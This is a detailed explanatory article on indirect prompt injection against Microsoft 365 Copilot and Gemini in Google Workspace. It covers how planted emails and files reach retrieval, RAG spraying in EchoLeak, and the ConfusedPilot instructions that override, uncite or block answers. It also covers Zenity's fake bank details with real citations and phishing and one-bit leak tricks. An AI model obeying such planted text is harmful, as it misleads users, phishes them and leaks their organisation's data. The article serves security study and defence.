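# Prompt injection against Microsoft 365 Copilot and Gemini in Google Workspace through shared documents and emails

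## What is a prompt injection through a shared document?

A prompt injection through a shared document is an attack on an AI assistant that reads its user's mail and files. The attacker writes instructions into an email or document, and the assistant reads them while answering an ordinary question from the user and carries them out as though the user had typed them. Martin and Yeung (2024), researchers at the security company HiddenLayer, demonstrated this on Gemini, the assistant in Google's office software, in *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation*. They sent a test inbox an email with instructions in white text, invisible against a white page. When the user asked Gemini about a trip to Cancun, it replied with a false warning about a compromised password and an imitation Google web address for changing it.

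Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, a term that Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and until their paper most people pictured a user typing hostile text into a chatbot to get around its rules. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that someone other than the user can write the hostile text. If an application passes web pages, files or emails to a language model, anyone who can write one of them can, in effect, write to the model. They tested this on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, and found that text hidden from visitors to a web page could steer the chat panel beside it. They also foresaw that attackers could email such text to assistants that read mail, and they counted Microsoft 365 Copilot among the new products that worried them.

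Google's current definition is close to theirs. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that the instructions may be in the tools a model uses as well as the data it reads, and that an attack may succeed without any direct input from the user.

### The two assistants and what they can read

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a paid addition to Microsoft's office suite. In Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams, it drafts text, summarises email threads and meetings, and answers questions. Employees can also use its chat window to ask about anything in their own mail, chats, documents and meetings. In its overview for administrators, Microsoft distinguishes it from Copilot Chat, which needs no extra licence and draws on the web and whatever the user supplies, and from the free Copilot for home users. The attacks concern the paid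 product because it is the one that searches an organisation's data.

Gemini in Google Workspace does similar work for Google's suite. Users mostly use it in a side panel next to the open email, document or slides. Google launched the panel in Docs, Sheets, Slides and Drive in June 2024, about three months before Martin and Yeung published their results (Google, 2024). Users typically ask for things like the time of their next flight, the main points of some meeting notes, or a summary of a project that spans several files, judging by the sample questions on Google's help page *Use the side panel to collaborate with Gemini*. To answer, the assistant must search the user's mail or files and read what it finds, which may include material that other people wrote.

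Both assistants act with the permissions of the person who asks. Microsoft states in its training material that Copilot accesses only data that the user has at least permission to view. Google says in its privacy documentation that Gemini will not retrieve a file or email that the user cannot open. This protection stops a junior employee from using the assistant to read the board's salaries.

The rule does little against a planted document, though, because it only restricts who may read a document, regardless of who wrote it. An email from a stranger passes the check because employees may read their own inboxes. The confidential contracts in the same employee's folders pass too. The assistant can therefore read the stranger's text and the contracts at the same time without violating any permissions.

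### Why the model cannot reliably separate a request from a document

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The application assembles that sequence from the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, and passages found by a search. The model then predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence, and repeats.

In a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. An applicant hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it. The recruiter meant the CV as data and the scoring rule as an instruction, but David C writes that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", so it does not keep the two separate.

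Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, compares prompt injection to SQL injection because in both the software joins trusted and untrusted text into one string. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C agrees that the attacks are similar but thinks the comparison is dangerous because it leads engineers to expect the same kind of fix for prompt injection. That kind of fix doesn't work for a language model, which has no separate channel for data.

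Applications wrap each stretch of text in markers that identify its source (the developer, the user, the model's own earlier output, or material that a tool fetched), and developers train the model to give fetched material the least authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined how far the markers control what happens inside a model. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each kind of marker and trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, to identify the marker from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the markers' effect on that activity.

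They then marked an entire conversation about gardening as the user's words, including a stretch written in the style of the model's own reasoning. The probe gave that stretch an 85 percent probability of being the model's reasoning and a 2 percent probability of being the user's text. When they marked text in a user's style as fetched material, the probe gave it only about a 9 to 20 percent probability of being fetched material. That figure would have been close to 100 percent if the marker had determined the result. Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the probe measured the least confusion to 70 percent where it measured the most. Whoever writes an email controls its style, which affected the probe's results more than the markers that the application controls.

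In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave small open models the same command in two settings, once as a request to execute and once as the content of a note to summarise. Given one example of each, a probe on the models' internal activity could tell them apart about 92 percent of the time, even when punctuation and format gave no clues. The models therefore represented the distinction between instruction and data, but it did not reliably control the outcome. In one set of tests on a model from the Qwen family, planted commands succeeded 46 percent of the time, and still succeeded 26 percent of the time after the researchers directly altered the model's internal state to counter them. Altering the internal signal never changed which tool the model chose at layers 8 to 16, but it redirected between 82 and 98 percent of choices at layers 18 to 22.

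The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Yu and colleagues' prompts said explicitly whether to execute the command or summarize it. Ye and colleagues made the wording contradict the label, which is what an attacker tries to do. Neither group examined Copilot or Gemini themselves, so applying their findings to the commercial products is an inference, though a natural one. Google does not claim to have solved the problem. Gavish writes that indirect prompt injection is not a technical problem that you "solve" and move on from, and David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever eliminate it the way programmers eliminated SQL injection.

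### The confused deputy

The harm a misdirected model can do depends on its permissions. An older term from computer security, "confused deputy", describes a program with wide permissions that someone without those permissions can trick into using them on their behalf.

The name "confused deputy" comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Norm Hardy described it in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988. Tymshare had a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run) with permission to write files in a protected system folder, where it kept usage statistics. Customers could also give the compiler the name of a file in which to save debugging notes. One customer gave it the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote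 the billing records.

No single line of the program was wrong. Hardy concluded that the compiler failed because it acted for two parties, with some authority from each, and could not keep the two authorities apart. He proposed replacing the file name with a "capability", a reference that both identifies one file and authorises the program to write to it. A customer could then pass on only the rights the customer already had.

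Copilot and Gemini are in a similar position to the compiler, except that they have one source of authority, the employee's, instead of two. They take direction from both the employee's question and any text the search brings in. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo et al., 2024) applied Hardy's idea to Copilot. It describes an attacker who had no access to the victim's other documents but could still change what Copilot told the victim about them. Hardy's remedy is hard to apply here because it requires the program to identify whom it is acting for at each step. For this reason, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to limit the damage from a confusion they cannot rule out.

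### What the attacker can achieve

The demonstrations on Copilot and Gemini produced false answers, phishing messages and leaks of private data. Greshake and colleagues listed all three threats in 2023, under the names manipulated content, fraud and information gathering. They also listed others, such as malware that spreads from one email assistant to another.

An injection can give a user an untrue or selective answer to a question about the company's affairs. A document that is merely wrong is not an injection. When RoyChowdhury and colleagues planted a sales report with invented figures and no instructions, Copilot set it beside the genuine report and linked to both, so a careful reader would have noticed the conflict. The document becomes an injection when it also instructs the assistant, for instance, to disregard the other sources. The injection makes the answer less reliable, which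 does harm only if someone acts on it.

Phishing in the assistant's voice is a false answer meant to make the user do something outside the conversation, such as entering a password on the attacker's site. The Cancun email is the standard example. An ordinary phishing email shows a sender's name and address, and many people have learned to distrust such emails. When the assistant repeats the message, the user no longer sees those cues, and the warning appears to come from Google. Greshake and colleagues anticipated this, suggesting that people might trust a search engine's output more than a phishing email.

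A leak moves private data to a place the attacker can read. In the EchoLeak attack, a single email led Copilot to put private information in a web address that pointed to the attacker's server. The security firm Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and it was fixed by 11 June. A leak is harder to achieve than the other results because, as Willison explains, it requires access to private data, exposure to the attacker's text, and a route by which data can leave. A false answer requires only the exposure. Copilot and Gemini have the access and the exposure by design, because they are meant to read mail and files, so attempts to cause or prevent leaks have mostly focused on the route out.

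### Who the attacker is

An outsider has no account in the victim's organisation, or "tenant", Microsoft's term for an organisation's separate space in its cloud service. An outsider can easily use email, since anyone who knows an address can send text to it without permission, but can also share a file. Martin and Yeung shared a document from one Google account to another, and Gemini in the second account then drew on it. Google describes the same sequence in its advice to users, where an attacker shares malicious content with someone who then unintentionally refers to it in a prompt.

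An insider is an employee, or anyone else allowed to save files where colleagues keep theirs. The insider needs no technical break-in, and a planted report does not stand out among the real ones. RoyChowdhury and colleagues built their study around a saleswoman who wanted to sway a decision far above her rank. They assumed the employee could store a document but could not alter the victim's prompt, tamper with the model's training or break into the underlying systems. They also complained that vendors' security documentation concentrated on threats from outside the company.

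Someone who already controls the victim's account falls outside this subject, because they can read the mailbox directly or ask the assistant about anything the victim can see, without planting a document. The defences are the same as for any stolen account, such as stronger sign-in checks. The distinction is less clear when an intruder takes over a clerk's account and uses it to leave a document where the finance director's assistant will find it. The intruder then counts as an insider, and the director's assistant is the confused deputy.

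## How does an outsider's file or email reach the assistant?

An attacker's text can change an answer only if it reaches the model. When someone asks a question, Copilot and Gemini search the user's mail and files for passages that look relevant and give the model only those passages and the question, because years of mail would not fit in one prompt. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. An outsider therefore has to get the text into a place the assistant searches, and the search has to select it.

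### From the index to the answer

The software builds an index before anyone asks a question. According to Microsoft's documentation on semantic indexing, Copilot combines two search methods. Lexical search matches words, while semantic search compares vectors, which are lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. In Microsoft's example, a user looking for the email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work need not remember the colleague's wording, because the search also takes in related words such as "elated" and "amazed". Microsoft indexes every paying customer's data automatically. Administrators can exclude individual sites on SharePoint, where teams keep shared files, but they cannot turn semantic indexing off.

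Microsoft indexes a user's own new documents almost immediately. Once a day, it indexes new files on SharePoint sites that two or more people can access. Changes to a file already in the index take effect immediately. On that description, an insider who adds a paragraph to an existing report would wait less than one who saves a new report. RoyChowdhury and colleagues timed such delays on Copilot.

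A RAG system usually cuts a long text into passages, called chunks, and computes a vector, called an embedding, for each chunk. RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe this general design and write that, to the best of their knowledge, Copilot finds passages by comparing embeddings. Microsoft's developer documentation partly confirms this. It says that the Retrieval API, which lets other programs query Copilot's index, returns "text chunks from the hybrid index that powers Microsoft 365 Copilot". The index is "hybrid" because it supports word matching as well as vectors, so comparing embeddings is only part of the search. Microsoft's *Retrieve grounding data* lists SharePoint, OneDrive (each employee's own file storage) and data connected from other systems as sources the API covers, but does not list email. Microsoft does document that Copilot searches mail by meaning, but it is an inference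 that Copilot cuts emails into chunks in the same way.

When the user asks something, the system scores the stored passages against the question. For the test version of its API, Microsoft defines the score as cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. Copilot ranks results using signals from the user's activity and close colleagues. This probably puts a stranger's email at some disadvantage, though Aim Labs' email was still retrieved. Copilot also applies the user's permissions at this stage, which Microsoft calls security trimming.

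Copilot then adds the passages it has chosen to the question and sends the combined text, which Microsoft calls a grounded prompt, to the language model. After the model replies, Copilot consults the index and Microsoft Graph (the service through which Microsoft's applications reach an organisation's data) again and returns the answer with citations. An employee who opens the citations may notice that a claim about company policy came from an outsider's email.

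Google's help page on prompt injection describes only what the user sees and does not mention chunks or scores. When a user asks Gemini in Gmail to summarise some messages, Gemini may leave out a suspicious one or refuse to answer. Gemini must select passages somehow, since it answers questions about large collections of mail and files, but assuming that its search works like Copilot's in detail would be guesswork.

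### Which mail and files the assistants search

Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?* divides Copilot's sources into work data, the web and whatever the user attaches. Work data means the user's emails, files, chats and meetings, along with customer records if the company uses Microsoft's sales software. Work data is on by default for users with the paid licence, and they can turn it off with a button in the chat window. Copilot then stops searching the mailbox but still reads anything the user attaches.

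For mail, Microsoft supports semantic search only in the user's own mailbox, not in shared mailboxes, archived mail, or a colleague's mailbox that the user has permission to manage. An outsider who writes to a company's general enquiries address is therefore less likely to reach Copilot than one who writes to a named employee, although ordinary word matching might still find the message. Microsoft is unclear about how it indexes an individual's material. On the same page, it states that a user-level index exists today and, a few lines later, that it will generate the index's content "in time".

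Gemini in Google Workspace draws on Gmail and files in Drive. In its safety advice, Google treats both as routes for attack and warns users to be careful with shared content from unknown senders, "like files in Drive".

### Why email is the easier way in

An email can arrive in a mailbox without the recipient approving the sender or opening the message, and the assistant can then search it. A spam or malware filter may stop the email, but there is little for such a filter to detect in a message with no malicious link or attachment. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, writes that the EchoLeak email could have come from any address.

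Copilot uses email from outside senders in its answers unless an administrator prevents it. Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026), a notice to administrators, announced a setting, off by default, that excludes these messages. DLP stands for data loss prevention, Microsoft's system of rules on how software may handle a company's data. Microsoft released the setting as a preview in June 2026 and, in an update of 6 November, postponed general release from January to June 2027.

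Office 365 IT Pros, an independent site for administrators, tested the preview in *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026). With the setting on, Copilot could not find the test message, a Google email about payments, although it was still in the inbox. The setting also applied to mail that had arrived earlier, so users may suddenly get different answers to the same question. It identifies outsiders by the domain in the sender's address, and any domain that the organisation has not registered with Microsoft as its own counts as external, including those of sister companies with separate tenants. Employees also get much of the information they need from customers and suppliers, so the site suggests applying the block only to likely targets, such as executives.

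A shared file has to pass more checks than an email. Its owner decides who can open it, and an administrator on either side may restrict sharing between organisations. The file's location also matters for Copilot, which, according to Microsoft, queries Graph "in the user's tenant". A file that an outsider shares from their own company's OneDrive stays in that company's tenant, so Copilot probably does not find it when the victim asks a general question, though Microsoft's description of the architecture does not cover this case explicitly.

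An outsider's file can still get inside the company in other ways. An employee may save an attachment to OneDrive, which Copilot searches. A company may also give outsiders access to its own spaces. Microsoft gives the example of shared channels in Teams, its chat and meetings product. A business partner who can add files to such a space could leave a document there for employees' assistants to find.

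Microsoft explains that sharing a file through a company-wide link does not add it to the organisation-wide index, and that the file enters an employee's own index only after that employee opens the link. Office 365 IT Pros' *Using Company-wide Sharing Links with Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024) shows a Copilot answer that cites a document shared by such a link. An insider who relies on a link therefore needs the victim to open it, but can avoid this step by saving the file on a SharePoint site that the victim already uses.

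The recipient seems to have to do less with Drive than with Copilot, judging by Martin and Yeung's test with a document shared between two Google accounts.

### What prompts the assistant to read it

In the simplest case, the user points the assistant at the planted file or email, for instance by attaching it or asking for a summary of the open message. The text then reaches the model without a search. Microsoft advises users to name a specific file when several similar ones exist, which is good for accuracy but doesn't help if that file is the attacker's. Ravia writes that earlier attacks that leaked data either needed this kind of direct reference or could take only a narrow range of data.

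A user may ask a general question without naming a document. In RoyChowdhury and colleagues' example, a sales director asks about fleece jacket sales in one region, unaware that a planted report exists. This helps the attacker because the victim only has to do their normal work, but the planted text must compete with everything else on the subject. If the user instead asks the assistant to "summarise my unread mail", it presumably selects messages by date, so the attacker's email doesn't need to match any topic.

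In 2025 Google began to show Gemini's summaries automatically above long threads in Gmail's mobile app. An attacker whose email is in such a thread doesn't have to wait for the victim to ask Gemini a question, but the victim must still open the message, and the attacker's text can influence only the summary of that thread.

### How a planted passage wins a place in the search

Attackers word their emails carefully mostly with general questions in mind. A toy example shows why the wording matters. Suppose an embedding has only three numbers, standing roughly for sales, budgets and staff matters. (Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single one rarely has such a clear meaning.) An employee asks about the sales budget, and the question's vector is (0.8, 0.6, 0). The store contains a genuine budget memo at (0.6, 0.8, 0) and an email about parental leave at (0, 0, 1).

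To get the cosine similarity, the search multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the results, and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the memo, both lengths are 1, so the score is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The email about leave has nothing in common with the question and scores 0.

An attacker now sends an email about sales and budgets that also contains instructions for the assistant. The instructions move the email's vector away from the topic, to (0.7, 0.5, 0.5). The multiplication gives 0.56 plus 0.30, or 0.86, and dividing by the vector's length, 0.995, still leaves a score of about 0.86. If the search passes the best two passages to the model, the planted email goes in with the memo because it has the second-highest score.

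The same email does much worse if the employee asks about parental leave instead, a question at (0, 0, 1). It scores 0.50, which in a real mailbox would probably put it behind many genuine messages about leave. The attacker could add a second passage to the email, this time about leave, at (0.1, 0.2, 0.9). The scores then depend on whether the system splits the email into chunks:

| Text | Sales budget question | Parental leave question |
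|---|---|---|
| Genuine budget memo | 0.96 | 0 |
| Genuine email about leave | 0 | 1 |
| Planted chunk on sales and budgets | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Planted chunk on leave | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| Both planted chunks as one text | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The last row uses the sum of the two planted vectors as a crude approximation of how an embedding model would represent the whole email. The combined text falls between the two topics and matches neither very well. Once the system splits the email into chunks, each question has a chunk close to it. Chunking is meant to help a search find the one useful paragraph in a long document, but it also lets an attacker cover many topics in a single email.

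Aim Labs calls this technique "RAG spraying". An attacker can send many short emails, each on a different topic, or one long email whose chunks each cover a different topic and repeat the same instructions. Aim Labs used the long email for EchoLeak. Ravia says an attacker could instead research the victim and guess what they will ask, but that this leads to retrieval less often.

The team also considered a subtler way to spread the chunks, by adding random characters to a text or swapping letters for similar-looking symbols. A language model can probably still understand the altered text, while an embedding model may place it somewhere else entirely. Aim Labs tested the effect on embeddings with text-embedding-ada-002, a public embedding model from OpenAI. The similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7. That would be a fairly good match in the toy example, but this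 model gives even unrelated texts high scores. It gave "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science" a higher similarity score than the text and its altered copy. An attacker could in principle produce many altered copies and keep those that spread most evenly over the possible questions. Ravia reports no test of how well a language model understood the copies.

In the final email, Aim Labs repeated the instructions under plain headings on subjects that employees often ask about, such as joining the company, common personnel questions and leave. The team did not use altered copies because Microsoft has not published which embedding model Copilot uses, so they could not calculate each copy's vector. Copilot searches partly by vectors, according to Microsoft's documentation, though Ravia leaves open whether it does. The headings would help with word matching as well as vector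 search, since they contain words that an employee is likely to type. Ravia reports that this was enough to make Copilot retrieve the email for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate.

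## How did planted documents change Copilot's answers?

Microsoft 365 Copilot reads a planted document alongside the genuine ones its search retrieves, so the first false report that RoyChowdhury and colleagues planted misled nobody. Most of *ConfusedPilot* describes what an attacker has to add to such a report to make it work. The attacker in the paper is an employee, but researchers at the security companies Zenity in 2024 and Permiso in 2026 got comparable results from outside the organization with only an email.

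### The false report that failed

RoyChowdhury and colleagues set their attacks in an invented company with three employees. Alice manages sales in one region, Bob directs sales for the whole company, and Eve is a saleswoman in Alice's division. Alice writes a memo on the last quarter's fleece jacket sales. It gives revenues of $11.1 million, $14.1 million and $25.3 million for three districts, all growing, and proposes expanding into a fourth. When Bob asks Copilot how fleece jackets are selling in Alice's region, he gets her figures and a link to her memo.

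Eve wants the company to pull out of the region. She writes a report with a similar title that puts the revenues at $1.1 million, $4.1 million and $5.3 million, says all three are falling, and concludes that the company is closing its operations there. She saves it on the shared drive, where Bob and Copilot can read it. When Bob asks his question again, Copilot presents both reports, points out that they disagree, and links to each. Bob would presumably suspect that one was false, and Eve would soon have to explain her report.

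An ordinary false document behaves this way. Here the citations protected Bob, but Alice's memo protected him just as much. If she had not written it yet, Eve's report would have been the only source on the subject, and Copilot would probably have repeated it with a correct citation.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues probably wrote the paper's sample dialogues by hand to illustrate the kind of answer they saw, so the wording may not be Copilot's own. In these dialogues, Copilot repeatedly credits Eve's report with Alice's revenues and Eve's percentages. For example, it gives $11.1 million as a fall of 65 percent, where Eve had written $1.1 million. The two links in the first answer also name the wrong authors. These errors remain in the fifth version of the paper, dated October 2024. If Copilot had made them, it would have blended a true report with a false one, a finding the paper never mentions.

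### Three instructions that changed the answer

In the first successful attack, Eve adds a sentence to her report stating that the report takes precedence over all other documents and that they must not be cited. Copilot then gives Bob only her figures. Alice's memo does not appear, although Eve has not changed it. The sentence worked at the beginning, in the middle and at the end of the report. The researchers list three wordings. One states that the document outranks the others, another that it alone has the correct data, and the third that everything else is out of date.

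The instruction removed the evidence against Eve's false figures, which a merely wrong document cannot do. But the two are harder to tell apart than they seem, as the third wording shows. Companies write in good faith that a new policy replaces all earlier versions, and an assistant should then stop quoting the old ones. RoyChowdhury and colleagues give a similar example, in which a user asks Copilot to summarize a sales report according to the company's guide to such summaries. Copilot can only do this by following instructions in a document it has retrieved, so a flat ban on doing so would break legitimate uses.

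The added sentence also works for any question on the topic, so Eve can write it once, and she doesn't need a language model to do it. The researchers contrast this with PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack in which a language model writes false text for one particular question.

Copilot still linked to Eve's report in this attack, so Bob could open it, see that a junior saleswoman had written the figures, and call Alice. But the link identifies only the source Copilot used, not what it left out, so a single citation does not show that the company's files agree.

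In the second attack, Eve also asks Copilot not to cite her document, on the pretext of privacy, so Bob gets the same false figures without a link. RoyChowdhury and colleagues think he may then take them for part of Copilot's general knowledge, which would make them harder to contest. Bob could easily defeat this attack by ignoring uncited answers to questions about his company's own figures. They object that rejecting every uncited answer would make Copilot useless to him, but that seems too strong. He would lose its help with fleece jackets until someone found the planted file, and in the meantime he would not close a profitable region.

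In the third attack, Eve's report includes a notice that its contents are confidential and may not be shared. Copilot then refuses to answer Bob's question on security policy grounds and gives him nothing from Alice's memo either. The refusal contains no false statement to check and no citation to follow, so Bob can't tell which document caused it. He would have to search for the memo by hand.

The paper gives two possible explanations. The notice may trigger a content filter that Microsoft built to keep sensitive material out of answers, or the model may treat everything in the prompt as confidential because one passage is marked confidential. RoyChowdhury and colleagues did not run a test to distinguish between them. The difference matters because Microsoft could adjust a filter more easily than it could change how the model processes a prompt.

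### How long the attacks took

To time the attacks, the researchers filled a SharePoint drive with text from HotpotQA, a public dataset for testing systems that answer questions from several documents. Their script can produce 500 folders of 1,000 files each. In the timed tests, the drive held between 100 and 500 genuine documents on the targeted topic, and the number of planted documents was 1 or 10 percent of that. The researchers asked Copilot the same question repeatedly and recorded when the answer changed. The table gives the delays in seconds for the smallest and largest collections.

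| Attack | 100 genuine, 1 planted | 100 genuine, 10 planted | 500 genuine, 5 planted | 500 genuine, 50 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override other documents | 74 | 84 | 336 | 406 |
| Suppress the citation | 213 | 262 | 623 | 687 |
| Block answers on the topic | 284 | 374 | 672 | 712 |
| Suppress the citation, after an override | 38 | 43 | 87 | 107 |
| Block answers, after an override | 57 | 62 | 104 | 138 |

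A single planted report among 100 genuine ones took a little over a minute to control Copilot's answer. The slowest attack in the table took almost 12 minutes, which is unlikely to deter a malicious employee. Planting ten times as many documents made every attack slower, which the researchers attribute to the extra material Copilot has to process. The other two attacks were much faster when an override was already in place.

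These delays are far shorter than expected, since Microsoft indexes new files on shared SharePoint sites on a daily schedule. Copilot may have found the planted files by ordinary word matching, or Microsoft may have indexed files differently in 2024. The paper does not investigate this.

With 500 genuine documents and 5 planted ones, the override took 336 seconds when Eve had access to all the genuine documents and 587 seconds when she had access to only half. This is odd because Copilot searches with Bob's permissions, so Eve's access should not affect what he sees. RoyChowdhury and colleagues report the effect without explaining it.

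The experiments show that each attack can work on the real product and roughly how soon, but not how reliably. Even the latest version of the paper does not report how often the attacks succeeded or which of the three wordings worked best, and its table of delays gives a single figure for each setting, with no measure of spread.

### Answers from documents that no longer exist

Copilot answers from an index, which can lag behind the files. In the fourth attack, Eve plants her report, waits until Copilot has indexed it, and deletes it. When Bob asks his question shortly afterwards, Copilot still answers with her figures, and its link to the report leads to an error page. The dead link should make a careful reader suspicious, but Bob can no longer use it to find out who wrote the report. An administrator might be able to, since SharePoint keeps deleted files in a recycle bin for a time.

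The sample dialogue for this attack is also puzzling. The printed report does not tell Copilot to disregard other documents, yet Alice's memo is missing from the answer, which is the opposite of what happened in the failed first attempt. The answer also names Alice as the author of the false figures, above a link credited to Eve. RoyChowdhury and colleagues claim on their project page that an insider can make Copilot attribute misinformation to somebody else. If that is true, it would be the most damaging of their results for anyone who relies on citations. But the paper does not test this claim specifically, and a dialogue with so many other errors is weak evidence for it.

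The fifth attack involves no planted text. If the owner of a confidential file shares it by mistake, Copilot may index the file before the owner withdraws access. Copilot may then reveal the contents to an employee who was never supposed to see them, even if nobody opened the file while it was shared. This is a fault in access control, not a prompt injection, and the information revealed is true.

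To measure how long deleted material kept appearing in Copilot's output, the researchers deleted some of a file's text or the whole file, then asked Copilot for a chat answer or a new document. The table shows the average number of seconds the material kept appearing.

| What the researchers deleted | Answer in the chat | New document |
|---|---|---|
| False text, from a file that remained | 74.4 | 38.8 |
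| The whole false file | 42.4 | Copilot could not produce one |
| Genuine text, from a file that remained | 183.4 | 143.2 |
| The whole genuine file | 164.2 | Copilot could not produce one |

The longest window is about three minutes. Eve would have to delete her report and hope that Bob asks about fleece jackets within the next minute or so. An employee seeking a briefly shared file would have to ask the right question almost as quickly. For that fifth attack, the researchers timed the deletion of genuine material, but the danger they describe comes from a withdrawn permission, which may take a different amount of time to reach the index. The researchers also do not explain why genuine material lingered so much longer than false material.

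The false figures last longer if Bob pastes Copilot's answer into a planning document, which then becomes a source for the next person who asks. Eve can then delete her report, and the figures will remain under Bob's name. RoyChowdhury and colleagues call this a cascading attack, and they combined an override with a deletion in an experiment. A citation is falsely reassuring in this case because it correctly links to a document by a trusted director who never checked the numbers.

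The same project page reports similar behaviour in retrieval systems built on other models, including Llama and Vicuna. Symmetry Systems, the data-security company whose chief executive supervised the work of RoyChowdhury and colleagues, claimed that the attack affects all major systems of this kind. That may well be true, since they all combine retrieved text with the user's question. However, the paper's measurements cover only Copilot, and Symmetry sells products to address the problem.

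### False bank details with a genuine citation

Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of Zenity, and his colleague Tamir Ishay Sharbat showed at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024 that an attacker from outside a company could control what Copilot told a user there. Bargury explains in Zenity Labs' *Copilot Vulnerable to RCE* (2024) that the attacker could send an email, a Teams message or a calendar invitation, and the victim did not have to open it. Copilot could even read a Teams message from another organisation before the user had accepted it. The attacker had to guess roughly what the victim would ask, but Microsoft's suggested prompts made that easier because the first was a request to summarise the user's email.

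In one demonstration, the user asks Copilot for a supplier's bank details, which are in a genuine company file. The attacker has sent an email on the same subject with a different account number, followed by instructions for Copilot. Copilot replies with the attacker's account number and cites the genuine file as its source.

Sharbat built this demonstration, and *Living off Microsoft Copilot* (Bargury, 2024) explains how it works. Search results reach the model as plain text in the prompt, so an imitation result inside an email looks much like a real one. The details needed to show the user a citation, such as the link to the file, are sent separately and never reach the model.

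Copilot's model cites a source by writing only a short marker containing the number of a retrieved source. Software on the user's side then replaces the marker with a link. Zenity Labs' *Phantom References in Microsoft Copilot* traces this step in the network traffic. Nothing in the process checks that the source supports the sentence beside it, so an attacker who controls what the model writes can cite a real file as the source of an invented fact.

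Sharbat and his colleague Gal Malka also found that Copilot could only cite sources it had already retrieved. For the bank-details attack, the genuine file has to be among them, so the correct account number is one click away. A clerk who opened the file and compared the numbers would catch the fraud. Bargury had expected citations to expose the attack, but his ironic remark on a slide, "Of course we all check references 100% of the time," implied that users don't always check them.

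Fraudsters have long emailed false bank details to accounts departments. Zenity's version adds a citation that makes the company's own file look like the source of the false details. The fourth ConfusedPilot attack left a link that no longer worked, which a reader might well find more suspicious than a link to a real and relevant document.

### A phishing link and a leak of one bit

Malka's demonstration used a citation to lure the user to the attacker's site. The user asks how to reach the administration page for one of Microsoft's products. The planted text makes Copilot search the web for the attacker's site, then reply with only a short, plausible phrase that cites the search result. Bargury's slides list a rule against printing web addresses and images among Copilot's protections, so the citation appears to have supplied the clickable link that Copilot would otherwise have withheld.

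Bargury also showed the technique to a reporter before the talk. TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections* (2024) reports that Copilot directed the user to an imitation of Microsoft's login page that collected passwords, and that the instructions were invisible in the email. Unlike the bank-details citation, this one correctly showed where the link came from, because Copilot had found the page by searching. A user who trusted the link because Copilot had provided it would have handed over a password.

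In *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot*, Willison describes the third demonstration, in which Copilot passed on private information. The user asks Copilot to summarize an email. Hidden text in the email makes Copilot check the company's files for whether earnings in a certain quarter were above a certain amount. Copilot then searches the web for one of two pages on the attacker's site, depending on the answer, and shows the user a link to that page, presented as the way to read the summary.

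Bargury describes this as sending data out through the choice of search. The attacker learns nothing from the search itself, because Copilot uses what Bing, Microsoft's search engine, already holds about a page and does not visit the site. The attacker learns the answer, a yes or a no, when the user clicks and the site records which of the two pages was visited. With eight pages, an attacker could in principle learn the answers to three such questions at once. This is a slow way to steal a contract, but it could be enough for someone who wants to trade on a company's results before they are published.

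Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* (2024) also lists three demonstrations that involve no planted text. They start from an account the attacker already controls, and in one of them Copilot writes phishing messages in the victim's style.

The evidence for the three planted-text attacks consists of recorded videos, slides that show the planted text, and the preview for TechTarget. It shows that the attacks worked at least on the occasions shown. Zenity, like the ConfusedPilot team, published no success rates. Bargury counted ten protections in Copilot and wrote that none of them prevented the attack as of 11 August 2024. He estimated that if Microsoft blocked his wording, finding another that worked would take a few minutes on average and a few hours at most. He reports no test of that estimate, and Zenity sells security for AI systems, but the estimate is believable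 because people easily find new ways around chatbots' rules.

### False warnings in email summaries

In March 2026, Microsoft published a Copilot flaw as CVE-2026-26133 in the public register of software vulnerabilities and credited Andi Ahmeti of the security company Permiso. The attacker's method had changed little since 2024, but Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* adds a comparison of three places where a user can ask Copilot to summarise an email: the Summarize button at the top of a message in Outlook, the Copilot chat pane beside it, and Copilot in Teams.

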